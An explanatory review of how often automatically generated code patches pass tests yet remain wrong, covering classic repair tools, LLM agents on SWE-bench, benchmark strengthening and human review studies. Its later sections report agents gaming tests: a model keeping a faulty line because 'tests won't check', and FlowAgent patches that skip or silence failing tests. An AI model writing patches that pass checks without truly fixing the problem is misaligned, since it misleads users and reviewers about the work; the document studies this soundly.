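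Le and colleagues also concluded that giving these tools more tests didn't reduce overfitting much, unlike in the earlier study of GenProg. They compared runs with a quarter, half and three quarters of the tests. Angelix's overfitting rate was 84%, 81% and 79% on the student programs, and 88%, 82% and 79% on the contest programs. In their main runs, which used all the tests, the rates were 75% and 54%. More tests therefore seem to have reduced Angelix's overfitting, though the other tools' rates on the student programs hardly changed.

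How a tool used its tests also affected its overfitting rate. By default, Angelix builds its constraint from two tests and checks the result against the rest. When Le and colleagues had it build the constraint from all the tests at once, its overfitting rate fell slightly on the student programs, from 75% to 70%, but rose on the contest programs from 54% to 81%. On the contest programs, Angelix produced 126 patches instead of 81, but the number that passed the held-out tests fell from 37 to 24. The tool had only about three tests to use for each contest program. The researchers think these tests were too weak to support a good constraint, and that using them all at once left none to check the result.

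### Real bugs in Java

Student exercises are small, and the C benchmark had faulty test scripts. Defects4J avoided both problems. It contained 357 real bugs from five open-source Java projects, each with the developers' fix and at least one test that exposes the bug.

Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, ran three tools on 224 of these bugs: Nopol and their own Java versions of GenProg and Kali. The tools produced 84 plausible patches for 47 bugs. One researcher studied each patch and defended the verdict to a colleague. They judged 11 patches correct and 61 incorrect, and labelled the other 12 unknown because they didn't know the code well enough to remove all doubt. The overfitting rate was between 73% and 87%, depending on how many of the unknown patches were wrong. The tools took 14.8 minutes on average to find a patch, while judging one could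 take several hours.

*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), an earlier report of the same experiment, credits five of the 11 patches judged correct to the GenProg version, five to Nopol and one to the Kali version. Ye and colleagues later ran their generated tests on patches that other researchers had labelled correct and found ten that were wrong. The original researchers agreed in all ten cases. Four of the ten were among these 11 patches, which leaves seven. The 12 undecided patches, however, included one for Chart-3 that two of the research groups later agreed was correct. With these corrections, the overfitting rate was between 77% and 90%.

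*High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021) applied the held-out-test method to all 357 bugs, using tools that included the more recent SimFix. Patches typically broke more than they repaired. Larger test suites led to better patches, but the effect was extremely small. Human-written tests usually led to better patches than generated tests did, as they had with the student programs.

By then, many tools used more than the test suite to choose a patch. Of the 638 patches that Ye and colleagues collected from 14 tools, 60% had been labelled overfitting. The rates for individual tools were very different:

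| Tool | Plausible patches collected | Labelled overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Arja | 190 | 91% |
| SequenceR | 73 | 77% |
| Jaid | 81 | 48% |
| SimFix | 46 | 26% |
| ACS | 23 | 22% |
| SOFix | 24 | 8% |

The lowest rates suggest that overfitting was avoidable in program repair even before language models. But these rates are based on few patches, and the people who built a tool usually labeled its patches themselves. Such labels are imperfect but still useful. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) compared them with the majority verdicts of independent annotators and found that about 89% matched.

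### Why the rates differ

Part of the variation is real, because a tool's overfitting rate depends on the programs and test suites it is run on. Le and colleagues ran the same version of Angelix on two sets of programs and got overfitting rates of 75% and 54%. The rest of the variation comes from how researchers judged the patches and what they counted.

Held-out tests can miss wrong patches, so the rate of wrong patches they give is usually too low, unless the tests also reject valid fixes. Strict comparison with the developers' fixes can make the rate too high. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed in text from the developers' version, so requiring identical text would have counted about a quarter of the correct patches as wrong.

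The denominator can matter just as much. Ye and colleagues give the overfitting rates in the study of GenProg, RSRepair and AE as 92% to 98%, higher than the 89% to 95% above. Their figures match the share of all attempted bugs for which a tool had no correct patch, such as 103 of 105 for GenProg. That share counts a bug with no patch at all as overfitting. Of the 18 bugs for which GenProg had a plausible patch, it had no correct patch for 16, or 89%.

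The overfitting rate of a collection also depends on which tools contributed the most patches. Arja produced 190 of the 638 patches that Ye and colleagues gathered. The overfitting rate is 60% for the whole collection, but 47% for the patches from the other 13 tools.

For these reasons, Wu and colleagues, who audited 33 studies and benchmarks, decline to combine the results into one overall rate. The drop from 95% for GenProg to 60% for the Java tools is weak evidence of progress because the programs, tests and judges also changed. Prophet's 14 correct fixes against GenProg's 2 are better evidence because both tools attempted the same 105 bugs.

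## How often do language models' patches pass the tests and still fail?

By most estimates, between 8% and 20% of patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests fail a stricter check. The failure rate is higher when the only test a patch has passed is one that a model wrote. In one study, 22% to 36% of such patches failed the developers' tests. Nearly all of these figures are for models released before 2026.

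### When the model writes the test

An agent that starts from a written issue has no failing test to work towards, so many agents write one. They use it to choose among several patches, or revise a patch until it passes the test. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025; the January 2026 revision of *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*) measured how far such a test can be trusted.

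The researchers used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For each task, Agentless produced a patch, and a program called e-Otter++ used the same model to write a test from the issue. The researchers then ran the patch against that test and against the developers' hidden tests.

Claude's patches passed the generated test on 229 tasks but failed the hidden tests on 50 of those (21.8%). GPT-4o's did so on 58 of 176 (33.0%). One possible reason is that a model that misreads an issue can put the same mistake into both the patch and the test.

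Next, the researchers tried to repair the patches that had failed the generated test. They showed a model the test, the code and the error output, and asked whether the code or the test was at fault. The model changed whichever it had identified as faulty, and the cycle repeated up to 15 times. It usually identified the code, and in 18 of Claude's 22 successful repairs, it changed only the code. In one Django task, the first patch failed the generated test, and the revised patch passed it but failed on other cases in the hidden tests.

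Of Claude's 22 newly passing patches, 14 failed the hidden tests. This raised the overall share of its passing patches that failed those tests to 25.5% (64 of 251). GPT-4o's share rose to 35.9% (71 of 198).

Ahmed and colleagues then hid the test from the model and told it only whether the patch had passed, so it could not tailor the code to the test. In a third version, they also withheld hints, such as which line was probably faulty. The table covers only the newly passing patches.

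| Model | What the model was shown | Newly passing patches | Failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Test and hints | 22 | 14 (64%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Hints only | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Neither | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| GPT-4o | Test and hints | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| GPT-4o | Hints only | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| GPT-4o | Neither | 16 | 11 (69%) |

The groups are too small to rank the three versions, but hiding the test clearly didn't solve the problem. This suggests that the high rates aren't due only to models tailoring code to a test they can read. The tasks that needed repair were also harder, and passing patches for hard bugs are more often wrong, as the earlier calculation about retries showed.

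Repair still helped slightly on average, with a net gain of five solved tasks out of 449. Eight of Claude's 22 repaired patches passed the hidden tests, but one of those tasks had been solved already, and two other tasks went from solved to unsolved. The other 14 patches were wrong. Most of them had been wrong before the repair too, but a failing test had given some warning, which was lost once the repair made that test pass.

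The researchers also ran the repair loop with the developers' tests instead of the generated ones. In that setup, 13 of Claude's 223 passing patches (5.8%) and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 (11.3%) broke other tests that should have kept passing. These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones, because once the model has seen the tests for the issue, only these regression tests can be used to check its patch, and they are unlikely to reveal an incomplete fix.

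### Patches that pass SWE-bench's own tests

In these experiments, SWE-bench's hidden tests decided which patches were wrong. Other researchers have checked the patches that pass those tests.

Researchers first checked passing patches by hand. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SWE-Bench+ team (2024) read those of a single agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, and found incorrect fixes among them. Another group did the same for ten leading agents. Reading patches is slow, and the work has to start again with every new agent.

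In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) checked all 877 passing patches that three agents (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) had produced for SWE-bench Verified. They did this in three steps, combining automatic tests with inspection.

First, the researchers ran each project's whole test suite, not only the test files that the pull request had changed. After excluding unreliable tests and tests of coding style, they found that 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed. One patch changed how Django encodes session data in an older format. The existing decoding function could not handle the result, so a test in another file failed.

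Many of these 68 wrong patches would do little harm in practice, because a project that runs its full test suite before accepting a change would catch them.

The second step was differential testing, running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing the results. The researchers' tool, PatchDiff, finds functions that a patch affects and prompts GPT-4o-mini for tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the reference patch, or the reverse. It runs each test 20 times with each patch to remove unreliable tests. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%).

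An issue often allows more than one behaviour, so a difference does not prove that a patch is wrong. In the third step, the researchers therefore inspected 77 of the 260 patches. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. When automatic evaluation was switched off, SymPy rejected ordinary points with an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the faulty check, but CodeStory's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. SymPy then accepted ordinary points again, but it also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. GenProg often took the same shortcut by deleting a faulty check. Half of the 22 wrong patches were regressions like this one, and six were incomplete fixes.

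One of the undecided patches was for Matplotlib, a plotting library, which crashed when a user tried to save certain figures with Python's `pickle` module. The agent's patch removes the figure's canvas, the part that caused the trouble, and leaves it empty when the figure is loaded again. The developers' fix keeps the canvas available. The issue doesn't specify which behavior users need.

If the 77 patches are representative, about 74 of the 260 were wrong. Another 23 patches failed the full test suite but had been missed by PatchDiff, which brings the total to about 97 of 877, or 11%. This estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable. Counting them all as wrong would give about 31%. Either figure could be too low, because PatchDiff may have missed other wrong patches.

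Eleven of the 22 wrong patches also passed the project's full test suite. By the same extrapolation, about 4% of all passing patches were clearly wrong and would have passed the full test suite too.

Later work sometimes treats differing patches as wrong. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the 29.6% as the share of patches that are incorrect, although Wang, Pradel and Liu found clear errors in only 28.6% of the differing patches they inspected.

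### Strengthened benchmarks

Another way to find wrong patches is to add tests to the benchmark, and these tests can be reused on patches from any later agent. Yu, Zhu and colleagues did this with UTBoost, which uses GPT-4o to write the tests. When a reference patch and an agent's patch gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand.

One task asks agents to make PolyFit, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn, cope with missing data. A patch by an IBM agent begins like this:

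```python
y = data["y"].dropna()
x = data["x"].dropna()
if x.shape[0] != y.shape[0]:
    raise ValueError(...)
```

The calls to `dropna` remove the missing values from each column separately. This works if the same rows lack both values, and the original test has missing data in both columns. If only *x* has a gap, the columns end up with different lengths and the function raises an error, which the new test caught. It is worse if *x* is missing in one row and *y* in another, because the lengths match and the function can fit a curve to values from different rows without warning.

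UTBoost found weak tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the original benchmark. For those tasks, UTBoost's new tests rejected 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) in Verified and 170 of 599 (28.4%) in Lite. These rates cover only the tasks where UTBoost found weak tests, so they are not overfitting rates for either benchmark as a whole.

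Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found a fault in the software that reads SWE-bench's test results from a printed log. When an entry ran over two lines, the software could mistake a comment such as "Regression for #9362" for the name of a test. With the software corrected, 64 patches for SWE-bench Lite and 79 for SWE-bench Verified turned out to have failed. As with GenProg's faulty test scripts, this isn't overfitting, because the patches never passed the tests. The researchers include these patches in their total of 345 wrong ones.

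Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found many more weak tests. They collected the patches of the 30 highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified as of December 2025, 11,041 passing patches in all, and strengthened the tests in two stages:

1. GPT-5 wrote new tests from the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests. The researchers' software then identified code related to the patch that no test ran, and had the model write tests for that too.
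2. The model made subtly wrong versions of the reference patch. Whenever one of them passed all the tests so far, the model wrote a test to reject it.

In one task, a file reader has to accept the marker "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. A wrong version that accepts only "NO" and "no" passed the original tests because those tests contain no other spelling. The second stage is meant to produce a test with "No".

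The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%) and affected 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Much of the effect came from asking a model for more varied tests, which affected 190 tasks. Adding tests for unexecuted code raised that to 198, and adding tests based on wrong patches raised it to 251.

The researchers describe the rejected patches as incorrect, though some may be valid. On inspecting the new tests, they found that those for 53 tasks were tied to details of the reference patch and could reject valid alternatives. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Without those 53 tasks, the tests rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

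They also examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 of the rejections to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes and the rest to smaller errors. No category covered correct patches that the tests had rejected by mistake.

In Yu, Cao and colleagues' main example, the task was to change how Django passes a password to the database program PostgreSQL. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches don't, so they fail if someone has configured the password as a number. The original test uses only a text password, and the issue, as the researchers summarize it, doesn't mention numeric ones. The new test may reveal a real bug, or it may reject a patch for not handling a case that nobody asked for.

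Li and colleagues were stricter about which tests they added. Their method, PROBE, also alters the reference patch and looks for versions that pass the existing tests. It found at least one for 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This shows how many tasks have tests that a wrong patch could pass, but not how often agents write such patches.

PROBE keeps a new test only if the reference patch passes it, at least one altered version fails it, and its result stays the same when the reference patch is rewritten without changing its behaviour. The last condition is meant to remove tests that depend on how the fix is written. The 1,014 remaining tests covered 211 tasks and lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2% to 9.0%.

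One patch that PROBE caught came from an agent called Trae, for an issue with Django's `escape` function, which makes text safe to include in a web page. The issue required a change to the function's output format. Another function, `urlize`, has to reverse that format when it turns web addresses into links. The developers updated both functions, but Trae updated only `escape`. The original test checks only the output of `escape`, while the new test runs the text through both functions and detects the broken link.

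### The rates side by side

The table collects the measurements. The first four rows cover patches that had passed a test written by a model, and the other rows cover patches that had passed SWE-bench's own tests.

| Study | Models or agents | Patches examined | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | SWE-bench's hidden tests | 21.8% failed |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with repair | 251 | SWE-bench's hidden tests | 25.5% failed |
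| Ahmed and colleagues | GPT-4o | 176 | SWE-bench's hidden tests | 33.0% failed |
| Ahmed and colleagues | GPT-4o, with repair | 198 | SWE-bench's hidden tests | 35.9% failed |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | Three agents, to early 2025 | 877 | All of the developers' tests | 7.8% failed |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | Same | 877 | Differential testing | 29.6% behaved differently |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | Same | 77 of the 260 that differed | Inspection | 28.6% wrong; about 11% of all 877 by extrapolation |
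| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | Agents to December 2024 | 584, for 26 Verified tasks with weak tests | Generated tests, with manual review | 15.7% failed |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | Agents to December 2024 | 599, for 23 Lite tasks with weak tests | Generated tests, with manual review | 28.4% failed |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 30 agents to December 2025 | 11,041 | Generated tests, partly corrected by hand | 19.8% failed |
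| Li and colleagues | Ten leading agents | Their submissions to SWE-bench Verified | Generated tests, with automatic screening | Scores fell by 4.2% to 9.0% |

We can't read the rows as a trend over time. The 19.8% is higher than the earlier 11%, but the researchers used different checks. The choice of tests alone can make a large difference. When Yu, Cao and colleagues also ran UTBoost's tests on their 11,041 patches, those tests rejected only 105 patches, or about 1%.

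The 11% is probably the best-supported estimate of clearly wrong patches, because people inspected a sample by hand. It is also the estimate most likely to be too low, because it counts doubtful patches as correct. The 19.8% covers far more patches and newer agents, but it counts some patches as wrong over behaviour that the issues may not have required.

Even the higher figure is well below the 60% for the Java tools and the 95% for GenProg. The drop probably reflects real progress, though the tasks and tests also changed, and the newer tools had no access to the grading tests.

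### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also reject a correct patch, as with the Django date widget. Yu, Cao and colleagues give a similar case from Astropy, an astronomy library, where the test requires one exact wording of an error message.

OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests that faulty tests or descriptions are common among the tasks that models fail. About 82 of the audited tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, have these faults, and tasks outside the audit may have them too.

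The two errors push a benchmark score in opposite directions. Suppose an agent's patches are correct for a share *c* of the tasks, the tests reject a share *r* of correct patches, and they pass a share *b* of wrong ones. The score is then

```text
c(1 - r) + (1 - c)b
```

The table shows three agents on a benchmark with *r* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2. These values are invented.

| Tasks solved correctly | Score | Error in the score | Wrong share of passing patches |
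|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 11 points too high | 34% |
| 60% | 62% | 2 points too high | 13% |
| 90% | 83% | 7 points too low | 2% |

The errors raise the weak agent's score because most of its patches are wrong and some of them pass. They lower the strong agent's score because it has few wrong patches that could pass and many correct ones that could be rejected. The true gap between these two agents is 60 points, but their scores differ by only 42.

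For the middle agent, the tests reject correct patches on 6% of the tasks and accept wrong ones on 8%. These errors nearly cancel out, so the agent's score is almost right even though it counts some wrong patches as correct.

Adding tests can catch wrong patches that used to pass, but it can't correct the opposite error, where the original tests rejected a correct patch. The 62.2% that Yu, Cao and colleagues give for the leading agent may therefore be too low, just as the original 78.8% may have been too high.

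Overly strict hidden tests could also inflate the rates that Ahmed and colleagues measured. Some of Claude's 50 "overfitting" patches may have been valid fixes that failed on a detail such as the wording of a message. But some of the 179 patches that passed the hidden tests were probably wrong.

Researchers have begun to measure how often generated tests accept incorrect patches and reject correct ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) presents a benchmark that runs each test suite on several correct and incorrect patches for the same issue. The benchmark excludes tasks whose own tests a language model flagged as weak or tied to one implementation.

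### Models released in 2026

No one seems to have measured the overfitting rate for models released in 2026. Benchmark scores are available for many of them, but these scores do not show how many passing patches are wrong.

The closest evidence comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*. They ran four models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers several programming languages. Three of the models came out in 2026, most recently DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in September. The four models produced 212 patches that passed and 188 that failed in total.

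The researchers wanted to know whether mistakes in a model's written reasoning led to faulty patches. They traced the faults in the 188 failing patches, but did not check how many of the 212 passing ones were wrong. They do describe two that were, both for the web browser qutebrowser:

- Qwen3.8-27B left a new feature for suggesting commands switched off by default. Only an end-to-end test covers this, and the benchmark does not run it.
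- DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added a missing JavaScript method for arrays in a way that makes the method itself show up when a program loops over an array with `for...in`. It kept the faulty line, reasoning that "tests won't check".

In both cases, the model handled only the parts of the task it predicted the tests would cover. Two examples are too few to show how common this is.

Better models may have lower overfitting rates, like the stronger of the invented agents above, unless the wrong patches they still produce are much harder for tests to catch. In both model families that Wang, Huang and colleagues tested, the newer model solved more tasks. DeepSeek went from 43 to 64 out of 100, and Qwen from 44 to 61.

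Yu, Cao and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and the scores of 13 agents fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than the 14.6-point drop on SWE-bench Verified. A 2026 model's score on SWE-bench Pro therefore probably includes some wrong patches, but the number is unknown until someone checks them.

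## What do human reviewers find in patches that pass?

Maintainers of open-source projects rejected about 60% of a sample of AI patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had previously accepted, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is wrong. People also approve wrong patches, and many patches now enter a project without any recorded human review.

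### METR's study of maintainers

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published this study in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The study covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

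The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects and asked the maintainers to accept each one or request changes, as they normally would. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 reference patches. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch.

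The maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference patches, although their projects had merged all of them. To allow for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted merge rate is 50%.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the score from the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps determine the averages behind them:

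```text
score - merged        = 34.9
score - merged / 0.68 = 24.2
```

Solving gives a test score of about 58% and an unadjusted merge rate of about 23%. The maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the passing patches, which is 58% of their acceptance rate for human patches. Even after this adjustment, they would not merge about 42% of the passing patches, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

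The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 reference patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted share of passing patches that maintainers would not merge between 27% and 51%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. They judged about 85% of the human-written reference patches to be at least 80% of the way there, so about 15% fell short. The unadjusted share of AI patches that met a similar standard was 23.8 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests, which means that about 41% of the passing AI patches fell short. The maintainers' objections to the AI patches therefore often went beyond minor details.

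### Wrong behaviour and poor code

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches failed on core functionality, because they did not resolve the issue or had bugs of their own. Some broke other code. Most of the rest had poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons describe overfitting, since a badly written patch can still behave correctly.

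METR discusses these reasons model by model and doesn't give an overall percentage for each, so its rejection rate cannot be converted into an overfitting rate. In the test-based estimates in the previous section, roughly 8% to 20% of passing patches were wrong. If the same range applied here, wrong behaviour would explain at most a third of the rejections, but maintainers may recognise errors that those tests missed.

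Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches changed as the models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on many more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches with faulty core functionality. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was hardly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, so its rejections are weaker evidence of overfitting.

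METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The maintainers also worked under artificial conditions. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR told them that the patches had passed tests, which might have made them less suspicious. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. But METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

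The adjusted gap also varied widely by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so a large gap there could come from either weak tests or a strict reviewer.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were state of the art at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the trend was reversed. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the results may not hold for 2026 models.

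METR also checked for the opposite error, patches that fail the tests but that maintainers would merge. The maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found an acceptable patch for only one issue. This result is much more reassuring than OpenAI's audit of faulty tasks, but OpenAI had selected tasks that its model often failed, and METR didn't choose its 31 patches at random. A patch can also pass a faulty test, so reviewing only failing patches can miss the fault.

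### Repair agents at Google and Meta

Companies have tried repair agents on their own code, where they can ask engineers about the results. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the agent Passerine on 178 bugs that Google's developers had already fixed. Passerine used Gemini 1.5 Pro and tried to fix each bug 20 times. Three of the researchers read the plausible patches and judged whether each was semantically equivalent to the reference patch.

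People had reported 78 of the 178 bugs. Sanitizers, tools that check a running program for errors such as reading memory it should not use, had found another 50. In the last 50, a test's result depended on which other tests had run before it.

| Source of the bug | Bugs | With a plausible patch | With an equivalent patch | Plausible patches but none equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 20 | 14 | 6 of 20 (30%) |
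| Sanitizers | 50 | 39 | 31 | 8 of 39 (21%) |
| Test order | 50 | 34 | 12 | 22 of 34 (65%) |

Each report of a test-order bug gives one order in which the test fails. A patch counts as plausible if the test passes in that order, even though the test may still fail in another. Rondon and colleagues suggest trying more orders to filter out patches that fail in other orders.

These percentages count bugs, not patches, so the share of individual patches that were wrong could be higher.

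*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) reports what engineers at Meta did with an agent's patches in everyday work. The agent starts from a failing test, and engineers see a patch only after it passes that test, a check by a language model and the company's wider automatic tests. From February to April 2025, the agent published 1,589 patches. Engineers reviewed 1,285 and merged 405, or 31.5% of those reviewed.

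Most of the other 880 reviewed patches were not necessarily wrong. In a sample of 100 comments from engineers, 47 concerned tests that someone had already fixed or that failed unpredictably, and 19 said that a partly correct patch was still useful. Engineers sometimes merged such a patch because it improved on the existing code, so not all of the 405 merged patches were complete fixes.

Some comments identified errors that the automatic checks had missed. One patch would have removed a setting that a program in production still used. Another reviewer almost objected to a legitimate change. The agent had commented out a check in a test, which looked like cheating, but an earlier change had deliberately disabled the function that the check tested. In both cases, the reviewer needed to know something about the system that the patch did not show.

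Google later deployed an agent called FlowAgent, which repairs test failures before a developer submits a change. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experienced developers reviewed its fixes for 195 failures and judged 131 correct (67%) and the other 64 wrong or not quite right. FlowAgent shows a fix only after the tests pass, so these 64 were presumably plausible patches. The reviewers did not own the code and may have made mistakes.

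FlowAgent can edit the tests as well as the program, because a deliberate change in behaviour often makes old tests outdated. This also gives it more ways to pass the tests without fixing anything. In one example, a patch makes the test software skip the failing test. Another wraps the check in code that catches the error and ignores it. FlowAgent also sometimes undid the developer's own change. An alert reviewer can easily spot such edits, and developers did not apply these.

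Since October 2025, FlowAgent has posted fixes to 295,508 changes. Developers opened the fix for 65,069 of these and applied it for 28,554. As at Meta, this acceptance rate is a poor measure of correctness. Some developers who didn't apply the fix had already fixed the problem, and others agreed with the fix but typed it themselves.

Open-source projects also reject pull requests for reasons other than a wrong fix. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) studied 8,106 pull requests in which agents attempted fixes. Failing tests and incomplete fixes often kept them from being merged, but so did timing and the way the project worked.

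### After the merge

A patch that people accept can still be wrong. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged pull requests by five agents in popular open-source projects. For each one, they looked for a fix within 30 days that changed at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether the later change corrected the earlier one. A researcher checked a sample of the fixes the model had confirmed and found it was right about 90% of them.

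Of 4,505 agent pull requests that the researchers could follow for the full 30 days, 203 (4.5%) received a confirmed fix. In a shorter period that covered both agents and people, 3.7% of agent pull requests and 2.3% of human ones received such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of task, so the comparison doesn't prove that agents make more mistakes on the same work. The pull requests included new features as well as repairs. But other research also suggests that agents make more mistakes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites a study in which developers removed agent-written code about as often as human-written code, but corrected it about 1.5 times as often.

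The 4.5% isn't an overfitting rate. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed within a month and errors that someone corrected in a different file. The agents themselves opened about 70% of the confirmed fixes, and those fixes could be wrong too.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a static analyser on 1,210 merged pull requests that agents had written to fix bugs in Python projects. Most of the new problems it found were poor design rather than bugs, but the bugs were often severe. The paper concludes that a merge is not a reliable sign of good code. The analysis mainly measures code quality, not whether the patches fixed the reported bugs.

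### Do people catch wrong patches?

METR's study shows which patches maintainers reject, but nobody independently checked whether the patches they accepted were correct. To measure how often people miss errors, researchers need patches they already know to be wrong.

Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014) ran an early experiment on how generated patches affect people fixing bugs, reported in *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*. According to *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019), each participant received either one generated patch or the location of the faulty method. High-quality patches helped participants produce more correct fixes, but a developer usually doesn't know a patch's quality in advance.

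*Program Repair: Automated vs. Manual* (2022) compared three repair tools with people, and also gave people the tools' output. Participants who had this output fixed more bugs correctly, but it also had a negative effect on the correctness of their work. They spent longer on the wrong patches, so they seem to have suspected a problem, but they were "still misguided easily".

Using generated tests, Ye and colleagues showed that even researchers looking for overfitting made such mistakes. A developer with a queue of pull requests has less time for each patch and may not be looking for overfitting.

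These experiments used tools that predate language models, so they cannot show whether patches from current agents are harder or easier to judge. They may be harder because they tend to be well written and come with a plausible explanation, or easier because the explanation helps a reviewer see what the patch is meant to do.

Reviewers can catch errors only in the patches they look at. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review. These AI-assisted pull requests got through faster and with less scrutiny when they came from developers with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. Pull requests written by people alone show the reverse pattern.

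Reviewers do not necessarily neglect agents' work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than human ones, although projects merged them faster. A quick merge may simply mean the task was small and well defined.

Human review is least common where automation is heaviest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The typical rate for AI pull requests was 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", who apparently run many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to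 below 30%. In projects that stayed active throughout, it fell only to about 40%.

### When output grows faster than review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of review under pressure. It draws on the work of 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company placed no limit on spending for AI coding tools.

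Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests.

The company coped mainly by relying on automatic review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
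|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Throughout the period, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, so the 21% probably understates how much code people examined. But by the end, nearly a third of pull requests had no human reviewer, so the only person who could have caught an error in them was the developer who submitted the code.

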